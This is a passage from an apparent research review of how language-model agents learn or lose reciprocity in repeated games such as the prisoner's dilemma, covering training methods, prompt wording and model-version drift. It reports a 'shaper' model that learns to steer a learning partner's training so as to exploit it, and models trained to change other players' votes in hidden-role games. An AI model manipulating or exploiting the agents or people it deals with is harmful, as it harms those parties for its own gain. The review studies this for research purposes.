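| Player | As first mover | In reply to cooperation | In reply to defection |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o before training | 97% | 98% | 2% |
| Self-interested version | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Moral version | 98% | 89% | 6% |
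| People | 30% | 31% | 6% |

Training on the self-interested examples removed GPT-4o's reciprocity completely. GPT-4o already reciprocated almost perfectly in this game, and training on the moral examples mostly left that unchanged, so the result isn't evidence that supervised training can create reciprocity. A better test would start from a model that doesn't reciprocate, such as the self-interested version.

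The moral version became more sensitive to the payoffs. It always returned cooperation in five of the six payoff sets, but did so only 32 per cent of the time in the sixth, where it also cooperated in 38 per cent of its replies to defection. In that set, mutual cooperation gave each player 45, while a lone defector got 90 and the partner 10. If one player exploited the other and each was equally likely to be the defector, they would average 50 each, more than they would get by both cooperating. This makes a shared rule of always returning cooperation less attractive, so the weaker reciprocity follows from the preference that Lu and colleagues were trying to teach.

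The self-interested version matched its target less well. It always cooperated as first mover, even when its own stated beliefs implied that defecting would earn more. In the same sixth set, it predicted that about half of the other players would cooperate whatever it did, which meant that cooperating first would earn about 27 points and defecting first about 50. Lu and colleagues suspect that their training data caused this, because cooperating first was the best move in many of the examples. They had chosen most of the examples to distinguish self-interest from other motives, and the model may have learned to cooperate first instead of learning to compare the payoffs.

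Prompting alone did not produce these differences. GPT-4o cooperated at a high rate whether Lu and colleagues' prompt described it as self-interested or as moral, and it did not respond properly to the payoffs under either description. The prompts contained no formula or worked examples, so more detailed ones might have done better. Without any special training, OpenAI's small reasoning models o3-mini and o4-mini hardly ever cooperated in this game, so the self-interested pattern doesn't require supervised examples.

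Supervised training has an advantage over rewards for teaching reciprocity. Each of Lu and colleagues' examples includes a reply to defection, so the model practises that reply 400 times however cooperative it becomes. A model rewarded for its moves against tit-for-tat practises it less as it learns to cooperate. But supervised training requires someone to calculate the right answer in advance, which is manageable for a single round with fixed beliefs about the other player and much harder for a long game against a partner whose strategy may change.

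## Training that takes the partner's reaction into account

Under plain self-play, chat models stop cooperating even when each update counts payoffs from later rounds. Those payoffs reflect how the partner responds within a game, but not how its strategy changes between games. Suppose the partner cooperates in round 4 and the agent cooperates in reply in round 5. The reply rewards the partner for cooperating, so the partner's next update will make it more cooperative, and the agent will benefit in later games. The agent's own update omits that benefit because it treats the partner's strategy as fixed, and reflects only that defecting in round 5 would have earned more.

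Opponent shaping is training that takes the partner's learning into account. Foerster and colleagues introduced the idea in 2018 with LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness". LOLA estimates how the agent's play will change the partner's next update, and accounts for how that update will affect the agent's own payoff. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the researchers' surprise when LOLA agents arrived at tit-for-tat, since agents that learned independently had kept defecting. According to Piche and colleagues, LOLA is impractical for language models because the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of weights.

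### The Advantage Alignment update

Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues (2024), in *Advantage Alignment Algorithms*, found a way to get a similar effect with much less computation. They assume that the partner is learning to maximise its own return, and that its probability of choosing a move rises exponentially with that move's expected return. The agent can therefore get the partner to choose a move more often by raising the partner's expected return from it.

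The agent wants to encourage the moves that helped it, and it can only reward them afterwards, by helping the partner in later rounds. So a move that helps the partner now should get extra credit if the agent has been doing well, and lose credit if it has been doing badly. The update does this by multiplying the partner's current advantage by the agent's earlier ones:

*C*ₜ = *A*ₜ + βγ*B*ₜ(γ*A*ₜ₋₁ + γ²*A*ₜ₋₂ + … + γᵗ⁻¹*A*₁)

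- *C*ₜ is the credit for the agent's move in round *t*. It replaces the ordinary advantage in the update.
- *A*ₜ is the agent's own advantage in round *t*, and the terms in brackets are its advantages in earlier rounds.
- *B*ₜ is the partner's advantage in round *t*, calculated from the partner's rewards.
- γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, which gives recent rounds more weight than distant ones.
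- β sets the strength of the added term. When β is 0, the update is ordinary reinforcement learning.

Training on joint payoff also gives weight to the partner's interests, but that weight is fixed and positive. In Advantage Alignment, the weight depends on how well the agent has done and can become negative. Duque and colleagues tested both methods with small networks in a simple bargaining game. The Advantage Alignment agents learned to retaliate, but the agents trained on joint payoff never did.

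Duque and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two players' advantages. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives a version of the formula for larger groups, which adds one such product for each of the other players.

### A two-round example

As an example, consider a two-round game with Axelrod's payoffs in which both players start out choosing at random. Each expects 2.25 points a round, so a player's advantage in a round is its points in that round minus 2.25. β and γ are both 1 to keep the numbers simple.

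In round 2, the agent chooses without seeing the partner's move. By cooperating instead of defecting, it gives up 2 points if the partner cooperates and 1 if the partner defects, an average of 1.5. The partner gains 3 or 4 points, an average of 3.5. The added term multiplies the partner's average gain of 3.5 points by the agent's advantage from round 1.

The table shows how much more credit the agent gets in round 2 for cooperating than for defecting. The agent's round 1 move is listed first.

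| Round 1 | Agent's advantage in round 1 | Own payoff | Added term | Total | Move favoured in round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | +0.75 | −1.5 | +2.6 | +1.1 | Cooperate |
| Agent cooperated, partner defected | −2.25 | −1.5 | −7.9 | −9.4 | Defect |
| Agent defected, partner cooperated | +2.75 | −1.5 | +9.6 | +8.1 | Cooperate |
| Both defected | −1.25 | −1.5 | −4.4 | −5.9 | Defect |

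The last column is tit-for-tat. The agent does better than average when the partner cooperates and worse when the partner defects, so the agent's last advantage is positive if the partner just cooperated and negative if the partner just defected. Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the own-payoff column, which favours defection in every row.

Piche and colleagues use a much weaker added term. In the prisoner's dilemma they set β to 0.5 and γ to 0.9, and divide all points by 5. This reduces the largest added term in the table from 9.6 points to about 0.8, which is less than the 1.5 points lost by cooperating. But their games last ten rounds, so the term can be much larger than in a two-round game. It can add up as many as nine earlier advantages, each of which also includes payoffs from later rounds.

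Small networks trained from scratch behave roughly as the table predicts. Duque and colleagues trained such networks on 16-round games, and the networks' cooperation rates, averaged over ten training runs, were close to those of tit-for-tat.

The added term becomes less useful once both players nearly always defect. Mutual defection is then the normal result, so its advantage is close to zero, and so is the product of the two players' advantages. Duque and colleagues prove that the added term contributes nothing when two players have already reached a Nash equilibrium. They present this as a guarantee of stability, but always defecting is also an equilibrium, so the method has to work before the players settle into defection. Chat models may avoid this because they start out cooperating some of the time.

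### Three games with different demands

Piche and colleagues used three games, each lasting ten rounds. The first is the disguised prisoner's dilemma, which tests reciprocity in its simplest form.

The second is Split No-Comm, the game in which players divide ten hats, ten books and ten balls. Each player values each type at either 1 or 10 points an item. These values change every round, and both players can see them. The players always value at least one type differently, but their values add up to the same total. Both players say at the same time how many of each item they want. If their claims for a type add up to more than ten, the game divides those items in proportion to the claims, so claims of 10 and 5 give the players 6.7 and 3.3 items.

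A player therefore always gets more by claiming more, up to ten, and bargaining cannot break down and leave both players with nothing. Piche and colleagues chose this rule because it gives the model something to learn from in every round. To cooperate, a player has to work out which items the other values more and leave those alone, so the cooperative move changes from round to round.

In the third game, Trust-and-Split, players exchange messages and then divide ten coins. Each player privately receives rock, paper or scissors. The two hands always differ, and the coins are worth more to the player with the winning hand. A player holding paper can't tell whether it has won until it knows whether the other has rock or scissors. Each player sends one message a round, and they take turns going first. The game reveals both hands and both claims after each round, so a player who has lied or been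 greedy can expect a response in the next round.

### Changes for language models

Piche and colleagues applied Advantage Alignment to Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, which required a new way to estimate the advantages. Duque and colleagues had trained separate networks to predict each player's return, but these predictors tend to be unstable when the player is a language model. A common alternative is to have the model answer the same prompt several times and compare each answer's score with the average of the others. In a repeated game, this would mean replaying the rest of the game several times from every round, so the number of games would grow exponentially.

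They compared whole games instead. Each batch contains groups of games that share a random seed, so the same item values or hands come up in the same rounds. The agent's advantage in round 3 of one game is its discounted return from round 3 onwards, minus the average return from the same round onwards across the other games in the group. This removes the effect of being dealt good or bad values.

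The games in a group can still have very different histories by round 3. A player stuck in mutual defection will often have a negative advantage whatever it does next, because the other games are going better. This makes the credit for individual moves less precise. It may do less harm in the added term, which needs to reflect whether the game has gone well for the agent. However, each return runs to the end of the game, so the agent's "earlier" advantages in that term also include points from rounds it has yet to play.

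The second change was to draw about half of the opponents from saved earlier versions of the model. Piche and colleagues argue that without this variety, a model can get stuck defecting because its partners rarely do anything else.

Storing so many opponents is practical because each one is small. Piche and colleagues trained only an adapter, a set of added weights about 0.1 per cent of the model's size. One training run on a single high-end Nvidia chip took about 6 hours for the prisoner's dilemma, 12 for Split No-Comm and 48 for Trust-and-Split.

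Piche and colleagues also had to choose β separately for each game. The model becomes greedy if β is too low, as in plain self-play, but if β is too high, it can earn credit for doing badly. This is because when the model's own earlier advantages are negative, a move that harms the partner makes the product positive. They tried three values and kept the smallest that reliably moved training away from greed: 0.5 for the prisoner's dilemma, 1 for Split No-Comm and 2 for Trust-and-Split. A developer training a model for a new game would probably have to repeat this search.

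Training requires both players' rewards, because *B*ₜ depends on the partner's. These are easy to get in self-play, where one program runs both sides and has access even to the hands that the players hide from each other. Once trained, the model doesn't need the partner's rewards, because it chooses its moves from the prompt alone. But a company that wanted to keep training its agent on real negotiations with another company's agent would have to estimate what each outcome was worth to the other company.

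### Results in self-play

The table compares a pair of copies of a trained model with a pair of greedy players and a pair of fully cooperative players. Payoffs are averages per player per round. The greedy and cooperative figures for Split No-Comm follow from the rules of the game, assuming every permitted set of values is equally likely.

| Game | Both greedy | Both cooperative | After Advantage Alignment | Less successful runs, out of eight |
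|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1 | 3 | 2.96 | One unstable |
| Split No-Comm | 82.5 | 127.5 | About 86% of the cooperative payoff | Two stayed greedy, one ended slightly below the maximum |
| Trust-and-Split | 27.5 | 50 | High in six runs | Two ended up greedy |

Two greedy players already get about 65 per cent in Split No-Comm, so the trained models' 86 per cent closed roughly three fifths of the gap between greedy play and full cooperation. The 86 per cent is an average over all eight runs. If the two greedy runs scored 65 per cent, the other six successful runs averaged about 93, much closer to full cooperation.

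In the six successful Trust-and-Split runs, the models learned to claim nearly all the coins with the winning hand and almost none with the losing one. Training on joint payoff produces the same division, but here the models learned to make it depend on the partner's behaviour.

The earlier comparison in the prisoner's dilemma is the clearest evidence that the added term matters. The same model averaged 2.96 points a round with the term and 1.0 without it (β set to 0). Both versions trained against the store of earlier opponents, so the difference in score comes from the objective.

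Piche and colleagues trace the poor runs to a mismatch between two programs used in training. Modern training often uses one program to generate the model's answers and another to calculate the updates, and in these runs the two began to assign different probabilities to the same answers. This made the updates unreliable, and the model drifted away from the required answer format. It then had to retry more often, which slowed the games and left time for fewer updates.

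The mismatch may not fully explain the failures, because the two greedy runs in Split No-Comm stayed at the payoff for persistent defection, where the added term has the least effect. A researcher could separate the two explanations by fixing the mismatch and restarting training from a greedy model. If the model still failed to recover, the limitation would lie in the method. In any case, because two of the eight runs failed, a developer has to check each trained model before relying on it.

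### Which kind of reciprocity the models learned

The model's strategy in the prisoner's dilemma looks like tit-for-tat. In a sample game, the model defects in round 3 after its partner defects in round 2, then cooperates in round 4 after the partner has cooperated again. The model behaves similarly in a sample from Trust-and-Split, where it claims all the coins with a losing hand after its partner has been greedy, then leaves them to the partner once the partner has left them to it.

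Piche and colleagues give conflicting descriptions of the model's strategy in Split No-Comm. The first version of their paper describes a strategy close to grim trigger. In its example, the partner is greedy once, in round 2, and cooperates in rounds 3 and 4, but the model keeps claiming everything. The revised version calls the strategy tit-for-tat and shows a different game, in which the model retaliates for two rounds and then cooperates again.

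Both descriptions could be accurate if different training runs produced different strategies. The objective favours retaliation after a series of bad rounds, but the formula doesn't specify how long the retaliation should last. In a longer game, the sum of past advantages can stay negative for several rounds after a partner returns to cooperation, so training can favour more retaliation than tit-for-tat allows. Self-play also gives the model little practice at forgiving once both copies cooperate reliably. A few sample games can't show how common each strategy is. Researchers would need cooperation rates after each kind of history, reported separately for each run.

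### ShapeLLM and the steering of a learning partner

*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) presents ShapeLLM, a method that gives the model enough experience with a learning partner to learn how that partner reacts. The method does not use a formula for the reaction.

One copy of the small model Gemma-2-2B is an ordinary learner that updates its weights after every 20-round game to increase its own payoff. The other copy, the shaper, plays five games in a row before each update, which counts its points from all 100 rounds. The update therefore rewards early moves that lead the partner to learn something useful to the shaper. The shaper's prompt contains the last round and a running count of each outcome across the games, which gives it some indication of how the partner is changing.

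Each player got 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one player defected, the defector got 4 and the other got 0. Two ordinary learners ended in mutual defection. When a shaper played an ordinary learner, the shaper averaged 3.96 points a round and its partner 0.10, because the partner had learned to cooperate almost every time with a player that almost always defected.

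Cooperation was high at the start of training. The shaper first cut its own cooperation sharply, then held it steady for a while, apparently to keep the partner cooperating, and finally reduced it again. Partners that began less cooperative needed encouragement for longer, but the shaper still ended up with 3.95 to 3.99 points.

The partner could have earned at least 1 point a round by always defecting, so it had failed to learn a much better strategy. One likely reason is that a model that almost always cooperates rarely tries defecting, so it has few chances to learn that defecting earns more points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on a model's own payoffs can therefore produce either a model that always defects or one that is easy to exploit, depending on the partner it trains with.

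A control experiment gave one ordinary learner a similar running count, limited to the current game, without the longer training horizon. Both players ended at 1 point a round, so the extra information alone did not produce the exploitation. One weakness is that Garcia Segura and colleagues adjusted the shaper's training settings for different games and partners, while the ordinary learners kept nearly the same settings. A shaper that met an unfamiliar learner in the real world would not have this advantage.

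The same method can steer a partner towards cooperation if the shaper's payoffs favour it. When Garcia Segura and colleagues raised the shaper's payoff for mutual cooperation from 3 to 6 and left the partner's payoffs alone, the two cooperated in nearly every round. The shaper averaged 5.88 and the partner 2.86. But this change means the shaper scores more from mutual cooperation than from exploiting its partner, so it no longer faces a prisoner's dilemma. They also considered rewarding the shaper with both players' points, but this would make it an equilibrium for the shaper to cooperate while its partner defects.

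Shaping also worked in the stag hunt, a game where two players get 4 points each if both hunt a stag, but a player who hunts one alone gets nothing. Hunting hare is safer but earns fewer points. Two ordinary learners settled on hare in nine runs out of ten, whereas a shaper led its partner to hunt stag, and both averaged 3.96 points. Here too, cooperation was already in the shaper's interest. With the unmodified payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper learned to exploit its partner, so a method that accounts for the partner's learning doesn't necessarily produce reciprocity.

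*Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also finds that what models learn about influencing others depends on the reward. Models trained on games of hidden roles learned to change other players' votes and decisions when the reward explicitly counted that effect. This shows that language models can learn social influence from rewards in a richer setting than a two-move game, although these games don't test reciprocity.

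### When both players can steer

Two Advantage Alignment players can cooperate with each other, even though a single shaper exploits an ordinary learner. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation based on extortion, a strategy that keeps most of the gains from cooperation but gives the partner enough to keep cooperating. When two extortioners meet, each rewards the other for cooperating, and both become more cooperative.

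Weis and colleagues tested this with small networks that took the history of a game as input, as language models do, but had no language training. Each network played half its 100-round games against another learner and half against simple programs with random memory-one strategies. It was not told which kind of partner it had, so it had to infer the partner's strategy from the partner's moves and adapt during the game.

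This ability to adapt also made the networks exploitable. When Weis and colleagues froze a network that had learned to adapt and trained a new one against it, the new network learned to extort it. When they trained two extorting networks against each other, both became more cooperative. In the full experiment, where a network played against both learners and programs in the same training run, ordinary reinforcement learning on the network's own payoffs led to cooperation without an added term like the one in Advantage Alignment.

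The cooperation disappeared if the networks played only other learners, or if they knew from the start who their partner was. Weis and colleagues argue that the networks then had no need to adapt to a partner's moves, so the other player could not steer them.

Piche and colleagues found that varied opponents alone were not enough, which seems to contradict this result, but their opponents were all current or earlier versions of one model that was becoming greedier throughout training. Random strategies cover a much wider range of partners, including some that strongly reward cooperation and some that ignore it. If Weis and colleagues are right, a language model that played half its training games against programs using random strategies should learn to cooperate without the added term, and a developer could train it without knowing the partner's rewards. Piche and colleagues could test this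 by replacing their store of earlier versions with random memory-one programs and leaving β at 0.

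## How stable reciprocity is across wordings, games and model versions

An agent that reciprocates in one experiment may stop doing so after its developer rewrites the prompt, changes the payoffs or moves to a newer model. Its strategy is stable if it stays the same under changes that don't affect the game and adapts when the incentives change. Researchers have tested both conditions on prompted models, most of them large commercial ones. For trained models, most of the evidence comes from one small model and a few games.

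### The effect of one added sentence

Pal and colleagues repeated their five questions nine times, adding a different sentence to the prompt each time. Most of these sentences gave the models a new goal, so they unsurprisingly played differently. When the prompt included “Exploit the other agent as much as possible”, all five models defected after every possible outcome, and only GPT-5 and Llama ever cooperated on the first move.

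Adding the instruction “Maximize your own number of points” is a better test of stability because it gives the model almost no new information. The standard prompt already states that the model's final reward is its total points over all rounds. With the instruction added, Claude Sonnet 4 switched from the Forgiver strategy to defecting in all 250 answers. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro never opened with cooperation and usually ended mutual cooperation. GPT-5 and Llama still opened with cooperation and maintained it, but both became less forgiving.

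The table shows the nearest named strategy for each model under five versions of the prompt.

| Added sentence | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | GPT-4o | GPT-5 | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Forgiver | Win-stay, lose-shift, loosely | Grim trigger | Between win-stay, lose-shift and Forgiver | Generous tit-for-tat, loosely |
| “Play like a pro.” | Win-stay, lose-shift, nearly | Little changed | Little changed | Little changed | Grim trigger |
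| “Maximize your own number of points.” | Always defect | Always defect, nearly | Always defect, nearly | Win-stay, lose-shift, loosely | Grim trigger |
| “Think about fair outcomes.” | Forgiver | Always cooperate, nearly | Forgiver, nearly | Forgiver, nearly | Forgiver, nearly |
| “Accumulate many points, but do not exploit.” | Always cooperate | Forgiver, nearly | Always cooperate | Between Forgiver and always cooperate | Forgiver, nearly |

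Always defecting to maximise points can lower a model's score. Two copies of Claude each get 3 points per round under the standard prompt, but only 1 with the added sentence. Defecting would make sense against a partner that always defects, but the prompt gives no reason to expect one. The models may have taken the sentence as a sign that the game is competitive. The models in *CoopEval* had a similar instruction and still often cooperated with partners they met repeatedly.

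The prompt "Play like a pro" sets no particular goal, and it barely changed how three of the models played. Claude had always returned to cooperating after exploiting its partner, but with this prompt it did so in only 5 of 50 answers. Llama no longer showed any generosity and played grim trigger. A developer who checked only whether the agents cooperated with each other would miss both changes.

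The cooperative sentences also had side effects. “Accumulate many points, but do not exploit” stopped Claude and GPT-4o from retaliating at all, although it contains no instruction to tolerate exploitation. A developer might well add a line like this as an ethical safeguard and lose the agent's retaliation, which is half of its reciprocity. “Think about fair outcomes” nearly stopped Gemini from retaliating (it cooperated in 48 of 50 answers after its partner had exploited it) but left Claude's strategy unchanged. We therefore can't predict how a sentence will affect one model from how it affected another.

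These results show that a single sentence can change a strategy completely, but not how often an ordinary edit would, because Pal and colleagues tried only nine sentences, each in one wording, and chose eight of them to push the models in a particular direction.

### Changes in the incentives

Pal and colleagues varied the expected length of the game by adding a sentence that gave a 1, 10, 20 or 50 per cent chance of it ending after each round. At 50 per cent, the game lasts two rounds on average, which is the shortest average length at which even grim trigger can sustain cooperation with Axelrod's payoffs.

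Claude played Forgiver at all four stopping probabilities, although Forgiver becomes easier to exploit as the game gets shorter. With a 50 per cent chance of stopping, an opponent that always defects against Forgiver can expect about 7.3 points in total, compared with 6 from cooperating. In the single-round version, Claude always defected. Its answers therefore seem to depend on whether there might be another round, and not on how likely one is.

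Llama was just as unresponsive, but this did no harm in this experiment. Once the prompt mentioned a stopping probability, Llama played grim trigger at all four values, and grim trigger is an equilibrium at each of them.

GPT-5 adjusted in the expected direction. After exploiting its partner, it went back to cooperating in 43 of 50 answers when the chance of stopping was 1 per cent, but in only 9 when it was 50 per cent. Gemini opened with cooperation almost every time at 1 per cent and less than half the time at 50 per cent. The size of that drop is uncertain because one table in the paper gives 10 cooperative openings out of 50 at 50 per cent and another implies 23. Neither model adjusted enough for its strategy to be an equilibrium at any of the four stopping probabilities.

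GPT-4o's cooperation after mutual defection rose and fell with no clear trend as the stopping probability increased. GPT-4, an earlier OpenAI model, had reacted much more strongly. According to Pal and colleagues, Akata and colleagues found that it defected in every round once the prompt mentioned even a very small stopping probability.

When Pal and colleagues told the models that a game would last exactly ten rounds instead of at least ten, only GPT-5 changed its play, defecting in the last round of every game. The other four models cooperated to the end, although defecting in the last round earns more whatever the partner does.

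In a further experiment, cooperating cost a player *x* points and gave the partner 10, with *x* running from 0 to 10. Cooperation is free at 0. At 10 it is pointless, since mutual cooperation and mutual defection then pay the same. A sensible player should cooperate less as the cost rises, and three models roughly did:

- Gemini opened with cooperation in all 50 answers when it was free and in 5 when it cost 9.
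- GPT-5 offered cooperation after mutual defection in all 50 answers when it was free, in 24 when it cost 9 and in none when it cost 10.
- GPT-4o also stopped offering cooperation after mutual defection, but did so abruptly, going from 47 answers at a cost of 1 to 5 at a cost of 2.

Claude played Forgiver at every cost from 0 to 9 and tit-for-tat at 10. Llama's answers were erratic. After its partner had exploited it, Llama cooperated 13 times out of 50 at a cost of 2, 30 times at a cost of 3 and 5 times at a cost of 5. It cooperated 47 times at a cost of 10, when there was nothing to gain from doing so.

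Claude kept the same strategy when the number of points it gave up by cooperating rose from 1 to 9, but abandoned it after a six-word reminder to maximise its points. An agent playing for real stakes should respond to the change in points and not to the reminder. GPT-5 responded to the change in points and kept cooperating after the reminder. It ran at high reasoning effort, which may partly explain the difference.

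### Layout, language and moral setting

In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) tested prompt changes meant to preserve the meaning. The prompt gave each agent a persona, a short description of it as strategic and keen to maximise its payoff. The persona was written as a paragraph of prose, a bulleted list or a table. Four models played ten-round games with Axelrod's payoffs, with 30 runs of each version.

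The researchers also varied how they described the game (in neutral, moral or risk-related terms) and how they presented past rounds. The table shows the largest percentage-point difference in cooperation between any two of these versions when a model played a copy of itself.

| What changed | GPT-5.2 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layout of the persona | 75.2 | 77.7 | 36.0 | 7.7 |
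| Description of the game | 19.3 | 3.3 | 9.0 | 8.8 |
| Presentation of the history | 6.2 | 2.7 | 13.8 | 1.0 |

All four effects of persona layout were statistically significant. The way the history was presented had a significant effect only on GPT-5.2, and the effect of the game description on Gemini could also be due to chance.

GPT-5.2 cooperated in 98.2 per cent of rounds when its persona was in prose, but in only 23.0 per cent when it was a list. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026), an earlier account of largely the same experiment, helps to explain the drop. It reports that, against a program that always cooperates, GPT-5.2 earned 2.00 points a round more with a table persona than with a prose persona. Cooperating with this program earns 3 points a round and defecting earns 5, so 2.00 is the largest gap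 possible, and GPT-5.2 must have defected in every round with the table persona and in none with the prose persona.

With the list persona, it earned 1.46 points less than with the table, which means it defected in about 27 per cent of rounds. So with the same persona, it cooperated in about 73 per cent of rounds with a partner that never defected, but in only 23 per cent with a copy of itself. The two papers' figures differ slightly, but by far too little to explain this gap. The likely cause is reciprocity, as each copy defects now and then, the other retaliates, and cooperation breaks down.

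In three of the four models, switching from prose to a list had a larger effect when the model played a copy of itself than when it played fixed programs; in DeepSeek, the effect was smaller. For GPT-5.2, the effect was 75 percentage points between copies and 27 against the programs. This comparison probably exaggerates the role of reciprocity, because one of the four programs always defects, and a reciprocator will rarely cooperate with it under any layout.

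The layout may also have changed more than the prompt's appearance. A list gives each trait its own line, which may put more emphasis on maximising payoff. Pal and colleagues found that a reminder to maximise points can turn a model into a defector. Repeating the experiment with a persona that doesn't mention payoffs would show whether layout matters by itself.

Ye and colleagues found that the moral description raised cooperation compared with the other two, but the effect was much smaller than that of persona layout. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (Backmann and colleagues, 2025) used a set of tests called MoralSim to place the prisoner's dilemma in a range of moral settings. According to Pal and colleagues, it measured how often and how reliably models chose the morally cooperative action over the selfish one. No model was consistently moral, including GPT-4o and versions of Llama 3.3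 and Gemini 2.5. This is evidence that the setting matters, but weaker evidence about reciprocity, because a model that retaliates against a defector would also look less moral on such a measure.

Language seems to matter as well. Pal and colleagues also summarise *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh and colleagues, 2025), in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3.1, Mistral Large and GPT-4o played ten-round games in English and Vietnamese with payoffs of different sizes. Huynh and colleagues labelled the models' play using classifiers they had trained to recognise four strategies (tit-for-tat, win-stay-lose-shift, always cooperating and always defecting). The labels depended strongly on both the language and the size of the payoffs.

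A translation shouldn't change a strategy, so the effect of language is evidence against stability. Higher stakes may justify different play if they change the relative payoffs, but not if they multiply every payoff by the same number. The strategy labels may also exaggerate the changes, because three of the four strategies look identical in a game where nobody defects, and grim trigger, which fits several prompted models best, isn't one of the four.

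### Drift between model versions

An agent may play differently after the provider replaces the model, even if the developer leaves the prompt unchanged. Affonso tested several generations of small models from OpenAI and Google on the same ten cooperation games with the same mix of opponents, so his comparisons between generations are fairer than those between large and small models.

OpenAI's small models became much less cooperative over successive versions. GPT-4o Mini cooperated in 50.3 per cent of rounds, GPT-4.1 Mini in 38.5 per cent and GPT-5 Mini in 6.3 per cent. GPT-5 Nano, which is in a smaller size class than the Minis, cooperated in 1.5 per cent. Google's Flash models became more cooperative, from 8.3 per cent in Gemini 2.0 Flash to 28.5 per cent in Gemini 2.5 Flash and 56.8 per cent in Gemini 3 Flash.

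Reciprocity changed along with overall cooperation. GPT-4o Mini's cooperation rate was 49 percentage points higher after its partner cooperated than after its partner defected. For GPT-5 Mini, the gap was only 8 points. The gap grew from 6 points to 43 and then to 83 over three generations of Flash, Google's small model.

Affonso's figures imply that moving from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini raises defection from 49.7 to 93.7 per cent of rounds, slightly less than double, while cooperation falls by a factor of eight. He mistakenly warns that a company making this move would get a model that defects 33 times more often. The factor of 33 comes from comparing the cooperation rates of GPT-4o Mini and GPT-5 Nano. The move would still be a serious change for anyone who relied on the older model to cooperate.

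The decline also doesn't appear in all of OpenAI's models. GPT-5.4, a larger and later model, cooperated nearly as often as GPT-4.1. Anthropic's larger models hardly changed between versions 4.5 and 4.6, though that comparison covers only one version update.

Affonso planned to repeat the games with different cover stories, goals and personalities but did not do so at scale, which makes the drift between model versions hard to interpret. If a change of layout can move GPT-5.2's cooperation by 75 points, successive models may differ partly in how they respond to Affonso's particular prompt. GPT-5 Mini might cooperate much more under another wording. The cause hardly matters to a developer, because an agent that keeps its old prompt will still behave differently on a new model.

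### Moving a trained model to another game

*Moral Alignment for LLM Agents* includes the most extensive transfer tests of a model trained on the prisoner's dilemma. After training Gemma-2-2B, Tennant and colleagues gave it four other two-player games, replacing only the numbers in the prompt and the labels of the two moves. They averaged the results over five training runs for each reward.

The partner in these tests moved at random, and in each game one move counted as cooperating and another as defecting. In the stag hunt, players do best when both cooperate. In chicken, each player does best by defecting while the other cooperates, but mutual defection is the worst result for both. In Bach or Stravinsky, the players want to make the same choice but disagree about which. In defective coordination, they also want to make the same choice, but mutual defection gives each player 4 points and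 mutual cooperation gives each 1.

The model trained on joint payoff cooperated almost every time in all five games, whatever the partner had just done. Tennant and colleagues measured how far its joint payoff fell short of the highest possible in each game. Compared with the prisoner's dilemma, the shortfall was smaller in chicken and larger in the other three games, and it was largest in defective coordination.

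Only one of these shortfalls comes from a mistake by the model. The table shows the expected joint payoff per round, calculated from each game's payoffs, against a partner that chooses each move half the time.

| Game | If the model cooperates | If the model defects | Highest possible | Share obtained by cooperating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 5 | 3 | 6 | 83% |
| Stag hunt | 5.5 | 2.5 | 8 | 69% |
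| Chicken | 4.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 90% |
| Bach or Stravinsky | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 | 50% |
| Defective coordination | 1 | 4 | 8 | 13% |

The ranking in the last column matches the one Tennant and colleagues observed. In the stag hunt and Bach or Stravinsky, the model lost points because its partner moved at random, and it could not have done better by defecting. In defective coordination, it could have earned four times as much.

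The model fails there because its training rewarded picking the cooperative move exactly as much as working out which move gave the best joint payoff. Every training prompt contained the same payoffs, and cooperating always raised the joint payoff by 2 points. Picking the same move every time is simpler, and the model could do it without using the payoff numbers. The good results in the other games are therefore weak evidence that it learned to aim for a high joint payoff, since always cooperating is at least as good as defecting in all of them.

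Tennant and colleagues suggest the first part of this explanation. They also suggest that the model may have been unable to take its partner's last move into account. That can't explain the failure in defective coordination, because a random partner's last move doesn't predict its next one, and defecting is the better choice whatever that last move was.

More varied training might solve the problem. Lu and colleagues trained their moral version of GPT-4o on hundreds of different sets of payoffs, and it did respond when the payoffs changed. But their model was much larger than Gemma and was trained by a different method, so the variety may not be the only reason. A direct test would be to train Gemma on joint payoff again with new payoff values in every prompt, including some games in which both players should defect.

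The model trained with a penalty for defecting against a cooperator transferred its rule more successfully. In all five games, it almost never defected after its partner had cooperated. But the rule doesn't refer to payoffs, so the model could follow it without reading them. In defective coordination, a sensible player would drop the rule, because cooperating rules out the best result for both players, but the model still almost always followed it.

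None of these tests varied the chance of another round, so they don't show whether a trained model would behave differently in a shorter game. We would not expect Gemma to, since its training updates probably gave its moves no credit for rewards in later rounds.

### Labels, positions and unrelated prompts

During training, "action1" always meant cooperate and "action2" always meant defect. The models still behaved as trained when Tennant and colleagues replaced these labels with "action3" and "action4", but not when they swapped the meanings of the original two. The models kept choosing the labels they had learned, so the selfish model appeared highly moral and the morally trained models appeared selfish.

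This is a clear failure of stability, because the payoffs in the prompt stated what each label meant. Tennant and colleagues also ran a separate test in which they trained a model on its own payoffs with the two meanings reversed from the start. It also learned to defect nearly every time, so the labels themselves were not the problem. A model can learn either meaning, but once it has learned one, it doesn't switch when the prompt changes.

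Success with the new labels may be less impressive than it looks, because "action3" comes before "action4", just as "action1" comes before "action2", and the cooperative move kept its place in the payoff table. When Tennant and colleagues reversed the order of both the rows and the columns, the selfish model appeared more cooperative than the morally trained ones. Reversing only the rows or only the columns made little difference. The models seem to have followed a familiar label when there was one and otherwise relied partly on order and position.

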